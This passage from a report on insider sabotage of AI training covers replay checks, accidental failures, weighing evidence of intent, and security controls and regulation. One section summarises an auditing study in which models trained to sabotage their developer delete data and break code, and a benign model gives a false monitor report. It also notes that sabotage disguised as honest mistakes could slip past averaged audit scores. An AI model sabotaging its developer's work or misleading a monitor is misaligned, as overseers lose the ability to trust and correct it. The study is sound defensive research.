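4. The reviewer loads the last checkpoint before each chosen step, checks it against its hash, and repeats the calculations with the recorded batches.
5. The reviewer compares the new state with the recorded one.

Replaying a small random sample of steps can be enough to detect damage. If 1 percent of the steps in a run are damaged, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. In a run of 450,000 steps, like the K2 Team's flagship, replaying 300 would take about 0.07 percent of the compute, plus the compute needed to get from a checkpoint to each chosen step. The sample would almost certainly miss damage confined to a single step. But if somebody edits the weights between two steps, no replay is needed to detect it, because the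 state at the start of the second step won't match the hash from the end of the first.

### Why honest replays can disagree

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A training run adds huge numbers of values in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the hardware finishes first.

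*DASH* (2026) repeated one part of the gradient calculation ten times with identical inputs. With ordinary software, the resulting gradients differed by up to about 0.0001, while software with a fixed order of addition gave identical results. Changing the type of machine, or the number of processors that share a model, can also change the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that these differences can accumulate over a run and lead to different weights and behaviour.

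A reviewer who replays training steps can allow for harmless differences in the results by setting a tolerance. Engineers first replay trusted steps many times on every type of machine they plan to use and measure how much the results differ. They then set the tolerance just above nearly all of those differences. A tighter tolerance catches more damaged steps but also fails more undamaged ones. Even if an undamaged step exceeds the tolerance only once in 1,000 replays, a check of 300 steps has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so engineers should replay a failed step before they act on it.

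Long replays need looser limits because rounding differences build up, which is a good reason to check many short stretches instead of a few long ones. Engineers should also check whether the differences keep pushing the weights the same way, even if each one is within the limit, because rounding errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

### The price of exact arithmetic

Developers can avoid tolerances by making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of addition in every sum, including sums that combine results from different processors. They also fixed the order of the data, which in ordinary software can change with the number of machines, and made each random number depend only on the seed and a position in a list.

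A single consumer graphics processor or laptop can replay any step of a run that used 48 data-centre processors. The audit program works through each processor's share of the data in turn, combines the gradients in the order the cluster used, and updates the weights. The hash of the result should match the published hash exactly, so a reviewer doesn't have to decide how much difference to allow. One machine could not feasibly replay the whole run, so the team proposes having many volunteers check a few steps each.

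Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, or nearly seven times slower including the hashes, which took about six seconds per step. To limit the slowdown, the team did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the run's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison run at higher precision. That increase is far larger than most of the damage a developer would be trying to detect.

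Other developers report much lower overhead, usually for a weaker guarantee. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic training software that its developer judges to have "minimal performance overhead" and also finds useful for debugging. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites an overhead of about 20 percent for matrix multiplication with a fixed order of addition, and notes that PyTorch, the most common training framework, guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. That guarantee is enough to replay a step on the same kind of machine with the same software. Donaghy and colleagues accepted a higher overhead to get results that also match across different kinds of hardware.

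Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable text generation, because the model trains on its own answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34 percent for one deterministic system. The system's developers have extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent fall in output when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, because the software forced the whole batch through slower code. A developer could limit the slowdown by making only some of the work repeatable, but could then check only that part exactly.

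Some researchers want to replace replay with cryptographic proofs that a calculation was done correctly. *OVIG* (2026) considers these too computationally demanding for routine training of large models. Hardware that attests to which program it is running is more efficient, but this assurance is only as strong as the hardware's security. For now, replaying samples is the more practical choice for a developer checking its own run.

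### Faults in both the run and its reference

Because of the problem fast16 illustrates, a replay should use different machines from the original run, with different administrators. It should also use software that someone else built from reviewed source code, in case the original program doesn't match its source. A separately written program is better still, because it is unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

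But two separately written programs are harder to match exactly, because they will usually round differently. Donaghy and colleagues support audits on several kinds of hardware, but the training run and the audit both use their company's own arithmetic library, so a fault in that library could go unnoticed in both. Two teams could instead write separate libraries to one published specification that fixes every rounding rule and the order of every sum. Their results should then match exactly, and a mismatch would mean that at least one library or machine was wrong.

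Even a fully independent replay only confirms that the run followed its recorded recipe. If an insider corrupted the data before the run, or falsified the ablation used to choose the learning rate, the replay will still match the original run at every step.

The other comparisons have the same weakness. The faulty loss mask that Wen and colleagues found, which kept the model from learning to end its replies, would have affected any small model trained with the same software. The forecast would already include the harm, earlier runs with the same mask would look normal, and repeating the small runs would give the same results.

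Developers need at least one reference that shares as little as possible with the run. They can keep an old version of the code and data, along with the recorded results of training a small model with it, and regularly train the same model with the new code. Comparing the results can reveal faults introduced since the old version, but not faults that version already had.

Public models are a more independent reference. Marin has released checkpoints from a wide range of run sizes, including several seeds for some of the larger ones, along with the means to rebuild its data mixture exactly. A developer could use its own software to train small models on that data with Marin's recipe, then compare its losses with Marin's. If its losses were higher by clearly more than the variation between seeds, it would have good evidence of a fault that might also affect all its internal comparisons. But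 this tests only software that can run a public recipe. A secret method or private dataset has no public counterpart, so the developer would have to ask a separate internal team to rebuild and test it.

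## Telling sabotage from accident

A forecast, a reference curve or a replay can show that a run has gone wrong. Telling whether someone caused the problem deliberately is harder, because large runs go wrong by accident several times a day.

### How often runs fail innocently

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model it trained on up to 16,384 processors, records that the training job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, and it attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Lockwood, whose website collects notes on large computing systems, lists among the causes 54 software bugs and six cases of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives a wrong result without reporting an error. That is one case every nine days, in line with Google's estimate for its Gemini models.

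Newer runs are larger and fail more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues classified 678 unexpected interruptions to a Meta job on about 32,000 processors. Software bugs caused 48 of them, numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37, and seven had no known cause. They estimate that a job on 100,000 processors would have a failure every 18 minutes.

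Small clusters fail less often only because they have fewer parts. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 processors. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 processors. That is about one failure per 1,600 processor-days, compared with one per 2,100 in the Llama 3 run.

None of these counts has a category for deliberate damage. Engineers classify interruptions by the component that failed, so they would probably record a sabotaged setting as a software bug. The counts can't rule out sabotage, but they show roughly how many accidental failures an investigator would have to sort through to find it.

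Some innocent faults look purposeful. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. An investigator could easily have taken that for a targeted edit, but the engineers found that the server holding those weights was faulty. They traced all 37 numerical interruptions to just seven servers, so a fault that recurs in the same place may only come from a bad machine.

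Defective machines can also pass a test, because the defects usually cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one such error at ByteDance. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

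Investigators can rarely tell from the symptom alone whether a machine or a person caused a failure. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 62 crashes in which a program used memory it shouldn't have. Engineers' code or settings caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21. Among jobs that hung, engineers' code or settings caused 5 cases and the infrastructure caused 21. If a person was responsible, investigators can't tell from the symptom whether they made a mistake or did it on purpose.

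### Three accidents that could have passed for sabotage

OpenAI ran into a puzzling fault while training GPT-4.5. The public account comes from a podcast with members of the team. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes one of them saying the job crashed once every hundred or every thousand steps, which was "very easy to dismiss". There were other symptoms, and they seemed to have different causes. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary of the podcast, the team voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes.

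Somebody reading the code eventually noticed that the run was using a path most people never reach. OpenAI wrote its own fast routines for most calculations but used PyTorch's standard ones in unusual cases, and PyTorch's routine for adding up numbers had a bug. Fixing that bug removed all the symptoms. The details are uncertain, since Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the damage as silent wrong results rather than crashes. An investigator who suspected sabotage could have counted each symptom as a separate act.

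The fault in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from the AI company Hugging Face, looked much more like the quiet sabotage that developers should fear. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that the run went smoothly for two days and one trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But when the team compared the model with saved checkpoints of its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, it found that the new model was worse at the same point in training.

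The team had already tested every change to the architecture and the data, so it suspected the training software. The old model fitted on one processor, but the new one needed its weights split between two. The team trained a small model both ways, and the split version had a higher loss and lower scores. Comparing the weights showed that the software had given both processors the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with correlated weights. Engineers found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, by changing a couple of lines of code, and restarted the run from the beginning.

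Hugging Face estimates that if it hadn't restarted the run, it would have paid almost twice as much for a model no better than the old one. The bug had also been present in the earlier 3-billion-parameter ablations, whose results "made sense" at the time. Two promising optimisers had become unstable in tests at that size, and the team chose a third. It suspects that the bug caused the instability but hasn't confirmed it. If it did, an accidental two-line bug damaged a training run and also led the developer to reject a good method.

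Anthropic's faults arose in the systems that serve its Claude models to users, not in training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model until a routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August, after which it reached 16 percent in the worst hour.
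- On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each word. They removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and this bug sometimes made the likeliest word disappear.

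Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. Its benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it with a short program that gave the right answer on ordinary processors and the wrong one on the specialised chips. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company extended its findings to another model as late as 12 September.

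People did suspect intent in this case. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic directly addressed accusations against it in its first explanation, and in the later report the company denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

None of the three companies has published evidence about its engineers' intentions, and a saboteur could have written the faulty seed line in SmolLM3's software. An accident is still far more likely, because programmers often make that kind of mistake and very few are saboteurs.

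### What one clue is worth

That last argument can be made exact. The odds of sabotage after finding a clue are

odds after = odds before × *K*

where *K* is how many times likelier the clue is if there was sabotage than if there wasn't. Suppose that one anomaly in 1,000 is sabotage, so the odds start at 1 to 999. An investigator finds a clue that is 50 times likelier under sabotage. The odds become 50 to 999, which is a probability of about 5 percent.

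Even a clue that is far more common in sabotage can appear mostly in innocent anomalies, because there are so many more of them. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 anomalies are sabotage. If the clue appears in half the sabotage cases and 1 percent of the innocent ones, it appears in 50 sabotage cases and 999 innocent ones.

A second clue of equal strength, independent of the first, raises the odds to 2,500 to 999, a probability of about 71 percent. That justifies a serious investigation but leaves more than one chance in four that the person did nothing wrong.

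Nobody has measured the starting figure of one in 1,000. It would be far too high for ordinary interruptions, since a job that fails every 18 minutes would then be sabotaged about every 12 days. It is more reasonable for anomalies that remain unexplained after routine checks, though one member of the GPT-4.5 team guessed that about half the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. If the true figure is one in 100,000, two independent clues raise the probability of sabotage only to about 2 percent.

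Clues are seldom independent, because one innocent event can produce several of them. Suppose an engineer changes a setting at three in the morning and nobody reviews it. These facts look suspicious, but an emergency repair would explain both. The weight of the second clue depends on how often it appears in innocent cases that already have the first. If it appears in 1 percent of them, as independence would imply, the probability of sabotage is 71 percent. If it appears in 10 percent, it is only five times likelier under sabotage, and the probability is 20 percent. If it appears in half, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 5 percent implied by the first clue alone.

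Investigators who search for clues are more likely to find coincidences. If a clue fits one innocent engineer in 100, and 50 innocent engineers worked on the damaged component, there is a 39 percent chance that it fits at least one of them. The clue is much stronger evidence if investigators decided to look for it before they knew whom it would implicate.

### Evidence of intent

Six kinds of evidence can help show whether a person meant to do damage. They are listed from strongest to weakest, though the order of the middle ones is debatable. All of them can have innocent explanations, several of which come from the three accidents.

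1. **Repetition after correction.** A colleague fixes a harmful setting and explains why, and the same person puts it back. Ignorance is no longer an excuse. But engineers sometimes work from an old copy of the code, or honestly believe that the fix is no longer needed, as Anthropic's did when they removed the workaround.

2. **Altered records.** Someone who edits an experiment's results or deletes part of a log usually knows that the record matters. On the other hand, automatic clean-up deletes logs too, and restarted jobs can overwrite files. It helps to check whether only the incriminating entries are missing.

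3. **Changes outside a person's task.** If someone who works on evaluations edits the learning-rate code, they should be able to say why. Many good engineers do this sort of thing out of curiosity. OpenAI's bug came to light because somebody went through code paths that hardly anyone used.

4. **Timing.** A harmful change may arrive the night before a reviewer's holiday, or a week after its author lost an argument. With hundreds of changes, some will do so by chance. ByteDance's engineers hold back less urgent code changes until a job next fails and apply them during the restart. This avoids an extra stop, but it means that new code and hardware trouble regularly arrive together. Lockwood, in *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, quotes a similar warning that engineers may naively blame a failure on the nearest cause.

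5. **A false explanation.** Saboteurs lie, but a wrong explanation isn't necessarily a lie. Most of the experts who voted on the GPT-4.5 bug were wrong. Few people can accurately recall why they changed a number four months ago, and some will invent a reason rather than admit that they forgot.

6. **Benefit.** Almost everyone at a developer gains from somebody else's failure, because computing time and promotions are limited. A company short of processors would also gain from quietly serving worse answers, and this may be why an accusation against Anthropic seemed plausible to people who had no other evidence.

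Altered records and a false explanation often occur together without sabotage. An engineer who has broken an expensive run by accident may panic, delete the evidence and lie about it. That is serious misconduct, but the damage was unintended. The best way to tell the two apart is to find out when the concealment began. Panic can explain why someone started hiding things after the damage appeared, but not why they disabled a check or prepared a cover story before making the harmful change.

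An unusual number of mistakes is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. Suppose honest engineers each introduce an average of three serious bugs a year, and that the bugs occur independently. About 8 in 100 would then introduce six or more in a year by chance. At a developer with 500 engineers, about 40 innocent people would have at least twice the average number, even if everyone worked on equally difficult code.

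### Anthropic's blind audit

No public experiment has tested whether investigators can pick out human saboteurs at an AI company, but Anthropic has run a similar test with AI models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model would catch one that openly tried to sabotage the company. The researchers gave an auditor five models, two of which were benign. The other three had been trained to sabotage work for Anthropic, such as by deleting data or breaking code, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere.

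An automated auditor ran the models through simulated situations from about 700 starting instructions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was working against the company at more than 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

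On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteur models. That model had learned to do as much damage as possible, and both its average scores and the auditor's summary report revealed the sabotage. The other two had learned from examples of subtler sabotage. Their transcripts still included blatant cases, even explicit statements of intent, and the auditor flagged nearly all of these individually. But the flags didn't appear in the overall summary, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models.

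The evidence did not show in the average scores because blatant acts were rare and ordinary bad behaviour was common. If a model produces 2,000 transcripts that each score 3 out of 10 for bad behaviour, and 20 of them change to a score of 10, the average rises by only 0.07. All five models behaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, which was more than enough to mask a difference of that size. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

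One of the benign models, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Taken alone, that looks like sabotage of safety work. Bowman searched for more clear examples and found none, which is partly why he correctly judged the model benign. Treutlein and colleagues also had the same model grade the work of all five models, including its own, for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage. It found some in the benign models' work too, but no destructive act there that a mistake couldn't explain.

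These results apply only partly to people. Bowman had evidence from hundreds of invented situations, and some of it came from the models' private reasoning. An employer can't return an engineer to an earlier state and test them in 700 variations of a situation. The audit also tested whether a model was inclined to sabotage, while people investigating an engineer usually try to establish whether they did one particular thing.

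The saboteurs were also overt. They weren't trained to evade an audit, whereas a person who risks prison has strong reason to be careful. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model whose sabotage always looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to detect. Auditors would then need to examine its average performance instead of single transcripts, which the automated auditor has not yet done effectively.

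Three of the five models in the auditing game involved sabotage. At that rate, a clue that is 50 times more likely under sabotage than under accident makes the probability of sabotage nearly 99 percent. If one case in 1,000 is sabotage, the same clue makes it about 5 percent. An auditor who does well in such a game could therefore still accuse mostly innocent people in an ordinary workplace.

Bowman's method is more useful to an employer than his success rate. An investigator who reviews an engineer's last thousand code changes should read the worst ten closely, even if the average change looks fine. If one of them seems damning, the investigator should look for a second example that doesn't share its cause.

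### The cost of a false accusation

If a developer accused someone every time it found a clue like the one in the example, it would accuse about 20 innocent people for each saboteur. If it waited for two independent clues, it would still accuse two innocent people for every five saboteurs.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much harm can come from mistaking a software fault for wrongdoing. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, for crimes such as theft and false accounting, because its faulty Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Shortfalls across many branches looked like separate cases of dishonesty, much as GPT-4.5's symptoms looked like separate bugs.

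A false accusation can end a career in a field where most employers know each other. It also hurts the developer. The real fault may stay in the code, because people stop searching once they have a culprit. Other staff learn that admitting mistakes is dangerous and report fewer of them, which deprives the developer of reports it relies on to find both accidents and sabotage. Suspicion will tend to fall on people with foreign relatives, unpopular opinions or a recent quarrel, because it is easy to imagine a motive for them.

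Missing a saboteur is costly too, particularly one who keeps their access. A developer should therefore begin with measures that it can reverse and that accuse nobody. A fair investigation could go in this order:

1. Engineers save the evidence before repairing anything, including checkpoints, logs, settings, code versions and the instructions given to AI agents. Someone outside the team keeps the copies. Some of this can be automatic. OpenAI's *Core dump epidemiology* describes database software that uploads a snapshot of a program's state whenever it crashes.
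2. They limit the harm by pausing the job or undoing recent changes. If they need to restrict access, they restrict it for everyone who works on the component.
3. Engineers from another team look for the technical cause, working from a list of changes without names.
4. They write down the innocent explanations, along with what each one predicts, and test them.
5. If a deliberate act is still plausible, investigators find out who made the change. They confirm that the account's owner was using it, as forensic experts did in the Lianjia case, and that an AI agent didn't make the change unasked.
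6. The person sees the evidence, gets access to the relevant logs and has time to answer. Investigators check the answer as carefully as they checked the suspicion.
7. Someone with no stake in the project decides, and records how confident they are and why.

The main reason to look for the cause before the person is that knowing who made a change affects how investigators read the other evidence. Once they know it came from a colleague with a grievance, an ordinary typing error starts to look deliberate. Saving the evidence first also reduces the harm if the suspect learns of the investigation early.

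This order doesn't suit every case. If someone appears to be deleting files right now, the developer should cut off their access immediately and apologise later if it was wrong. It can also suspend a person on full pay when the evidence is strong but incomplete. Outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance followed steps like these before it dismissed its intern.

Investigators will sometimes fix the damage without finding out why it happened. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. A developer can revert a suspicious setting in the same way. It should record the case as unexplained, not as an accident. Repetition is the strongest evidence of intent, and nobody will recognise a second occurrence without a record of the first.

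## Controls, audits and rules that reduce the opportunity

Controls can reduce the opportunity for sabotage before there is any damage to investigate. They limit what one person can change alone and keep a record of who changed what, whether or not anyone is under suspicion.

### One change, from proposal to launch

Suppose an engineer wants to raise the peak learning rate of the next large run from 0.0002 to 0.0003, and cites an ablation in which the higher rate did better. Without controls, the engineer could edit one number in a configuration file and launch the job.

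The simplest control is to give each change to the run a named owner, who writes down the old and new values, the reason, the supporting experiments and the expected effect on the loss. This mainly protects the run, because people are more careful with changes made under their name, and colleagues know whom to ask if something goes wrong. It also protects the research if every supporting experiment has an owner too. It doesn't stop a saboteur who has a good cover story, or prevent an honest owner from relying on a colleague's false result.

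The launch software should then block the change until a second person approves it. Comparing the number with the proposal protects the run from typos and crude tampering. To protect the research as well, the reviewer has to read the raw logs of the ablation and perhaps ask someone to repeat it.

Two people who work together can defeat this rule, but assigning reviewers at random makes that harder. If 200 engineers can review such changes and two are colluding, a colluding author will draw the accomplice one time in 199, rather than every time, as could happen if the author chose the reviewer. An author who kept withdrawing and resubmitting the proposal would have a 22 percent chance of drawing the accomplice within 50 attempts, so a resubmitted proposal should go back to its first reviewer. However, few of the 200 will know much about learning rates, and limiting the pool to ten experts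 raises the chance to one in nine if both colluders are among them.

An executive who can override the system can skip the reviewer. Developers can't easily abolish overrides, because a run may need an urgent repair at night. They can expose abuse, though not prevent it, by having each override expire after a day and automatically notify someone the executive doesn't manage, such as a board member.

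The proposal, the approval and any override go into a tamper-evident log, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash changes and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to someone whose copy the administrator can't change. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that can be written only once. A log can protect all three targets, since it can cover experiments and test results as well as the run. But it also preserves entries that were false when they were written, and it is useless if nobody reads it.

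Before the launch, the approvers digitally sign the configuration, the code and the list of data files they approved. Anyone can calculate a checksum for a replacement file, but only the holder of a secret key can sign it. The launch software checks the signatures and stops if one doesn't match.

Signing is harder once training starts, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider storing the weights, gradients, optimiser state and data batches for each step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. For the K2 Team's flagship, at an assumed 12 bytes per parameter, the weights and optimiser state alone would take up 4.5 terabytes per step, or about 2 million terabytes over the run. Storing a 32-byte hash of each step would take up only 14 megabytes in total, and full checkpoints every 250 steps would add about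 8,100 terabytes. Together with the recorded batches and settings, these would let a reviewer replay chosen steps.

Signatures protect the training run and the evaluations, the latter by showing that the model the developer releases is the one the testers examined. They don't protect the research, or help with data that was bad before it was signed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing the data filters separately by planting samples that the filters should catch. If a filter normally catches 198 of 200 planted samples but then catches only 180, somebody has probably changed or broken it.

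After the run, people who didn't train the model should evaluate it. They should report to a different manager and use a harness that the trainers can't edit. This mainly protects the evaluations, but it also gives someone with no stake in the run a chance to notice damage to it. Similarly, the inventor of a research method shouldn't run the test used to decide whether to adopt it. None of this helps if the saboteur is an evaluator or manages both groups. A team in which the same four people design and run everything may also be too small to separate these roles.

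Limits on access protect all three targets if they apply to experiments and test software as well as to the main run. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 would lower the yearly chance of an attempt from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The true reduction is probably smaller, because a state looking for a recruit would concentrate on those 50.

When the engineer leaves, the developer should remove their accounts, keys and scheduled jobs the same day, along with the permissions of any AI agents that act for them. If it is dismissing the engineer, it should do this before telling them. This protects all three targets from a former employee with a grudge, but not from anything the person left behind. Davis Lu's code at Eaton included a kill switch that locked out other users once the company disabled his account. A colleague should therefore review the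 engineer's recent changes and become the named owner of whatever stays in use.

### What the controls cost

Reviews take staff time and slow research down, but how much depends heavily on what the developer reviews. Suppose a developer makes 40 changes a month to its main run and launches 5,000 small experiments. Spending an hour reviewing each change to the run would take a quarter of one person's time. Spending an hour on each experiment would take about 31 people, and researchers would have to wait for permission to try ideas that might fail within hours. Reviewing a random 5 percent of the experiments afterwards would take one or two people and wouldn't delay the research. Banerjee and Aarne think that lost productivity keeps companies from adopting many security measures, and they want research into versions that developers would find less burdensome.

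Monitoring can also become surveillance. Most engineers would accept a record of changes to a shared configuration file, but many would object to their employer reading their private messages. Resentment is one motive for sabotage, so heavy surveillance could increase the risk. Banks record their traders' calls and can still hire traders, which suggests that staff will tolerate some intrusion, but those calls contain the deals themselves, whereas an engineer's harmful change is in the code. It makes sense to log the systems first, and to look at personal communications only with a specific reason and the approval of someone outside the security team.

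Suspicion of foreign-born employees is unfair and a poor way to find saboteurs. Suppose 400 of a developer's 1,000 staff were born abroad, one of the 1,000 works for a foreign state, and each foreign-born employee is five times as likely as each other employee to be that person. Each foreign-born employee would still have only about a 1 in 520 chance of being the agent. A developer that watched only those 400 would have a 23 percent chance of missing the agent.

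Screening staff by nationality would also drive away people a lab needs. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. States do put pressure on citizens with family at home, which is a reason to offer those employees confidential help. The controls on a learning-rate change work the same way wherever the engineer was born, and background checks can depend on a person's access instead of their nationality.

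The danger to whistleblowers is harder to address. A log of who opened which document helps catch a thief, but it also helps a company identify who told a regulator about a suppressed safety result. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report how they flag and review employees who show "concerning behavior", a description that might easily fit an employee who has just told the board that a model is dangerous.

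A developer can put strict limits on changes without making it much harder to raise an alarm, because a whistleblower usually only has to read and copy files. Tamper-evident logs can even help whistleblowers by proving that a manager altered a test result. Security conflicts more with whistleblowing when a developer also wants to prevent theft, because a thief and a whistleblower may copy the same files.

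Whistleblowers need a way to report that bypasses both their managers and the security team. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Many engineers who might see a falsified result are therefore unprotected. Extending the protection to all technical staff and contractors would be a simple improvement and would give people who fear the technology an alternative to sabotage.

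### From guarding secrets to guarding integrity

The best-known security standard for AI developers is about theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels (SLs) based on interviews with 32 experts. The team sizes and budgets in this table come from Banerjee and Aarne's account of the top three levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of operation | Measures aimed at staff |
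|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | — | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | — | Regular training; insiders are not among the threats considered |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 10 people, up to $1 million | Insider threat programme; several people approve sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Advanced insider threat programme; occasional integrity tests of employees |
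| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years, close to $1 billion | Nobody enters the most secure areas unsupervised |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, especially about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

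RAND deliberately left integrity out of its scope, but some of its measures also help against sabotage, such as shared approval, comparing machines with a known good configuration, and security tests that simulate an insider. Others do almost nothing against it. Limiting how fast data can leave a server slows the theft of terabytes of weights, but a saboteur may only need to change a few bytes on the server.

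RAND's levels also mostly leave out research on smaller models. That makes sense for preventing theft, because few people would bother to steal a small experimental model. But ablations and scaling laws come from small models, so a developer that followed the levels closely could end up least protecting the research that determines how the large run is done.

Work since then has mostly continued in the same direction. The SL5 Task Force is developing standards for protecting weights from the most capable states, and the US government's AI Action Plan has called for more secure AI infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity still has no equivalent of RAND's framework. They recommend that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards that cover secrecy and integrity together, so that companies would not face competing sets of rules.

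The writers of a single standard would also have to deal with conflicts between the two aims. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that no insider understands all of them. They concede that this may make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who see the whole pipeline, which could leave a developer worried about sabotage worse off.

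They make three other recommendations:

- **Test attacks.** Government teams would try to break into AI companies, and specialist firms would try to corrupt models in copies of the training system. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year large federal contractors might have to take part. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which American officials attacked their own military networks with publicly available tools and found the defences inadequate.
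- **Shared warnings.** Developers and security agencies would exchange reports of attacks through a new centre, with legal protection from competition law.
- **Research funding.** Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, to work on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted AI systems.

Test attacks seem to be the most useful measure against insider sabotage. A developer could give a tester an ordinary engineer's access, have them plant 20 known faults in a copy of the training system, and count how many its controls catch. Nobody has published such a figure, and without one a developer can't tell whether its controls catch most sabotage or very little. Sharing warnings would also help, if companies were willing to report cases they now settle quietly.

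### What companies and governments require

A developer pays most of the cost of a ruined training run itself, so it already has a strong reason to prevent one. The case for regulation is stronger for falsified safety tests, because the public may suffer the harm.

The European Union has the most specific rules on insiders. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which binds only its signatories. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must state which attackers they defend against, including insiders. They must also meet four requirements on insider threats, including background checks on employees and contractors. The code's passage on sabotage, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, refers to "sabotage carried out by models".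 Staff who sabotage a run come under the general term "insider threats".

The code also requires outside evaluations of models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers are exempt if they can show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Outside evaluators could expose a false safety score, but they would learn little about how the training run went.

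California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly identical texts. Delaney and colleagues explain that both laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally, and to report on the internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws set no minimum standard for the plan.

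SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. This requirement comes closest to addressing sabotage by staff, but it doesn't clearly cover an authorised engineer who enters a harmful setting, and it doesn't cover a researcher who falsifies an ablation. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Unauthorised changes to weights count as one only if somebody is hurt or killed, so a company could lose a $432 million run to sabotage without having to tell the state.

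The newest American document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. It is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promise four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
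2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

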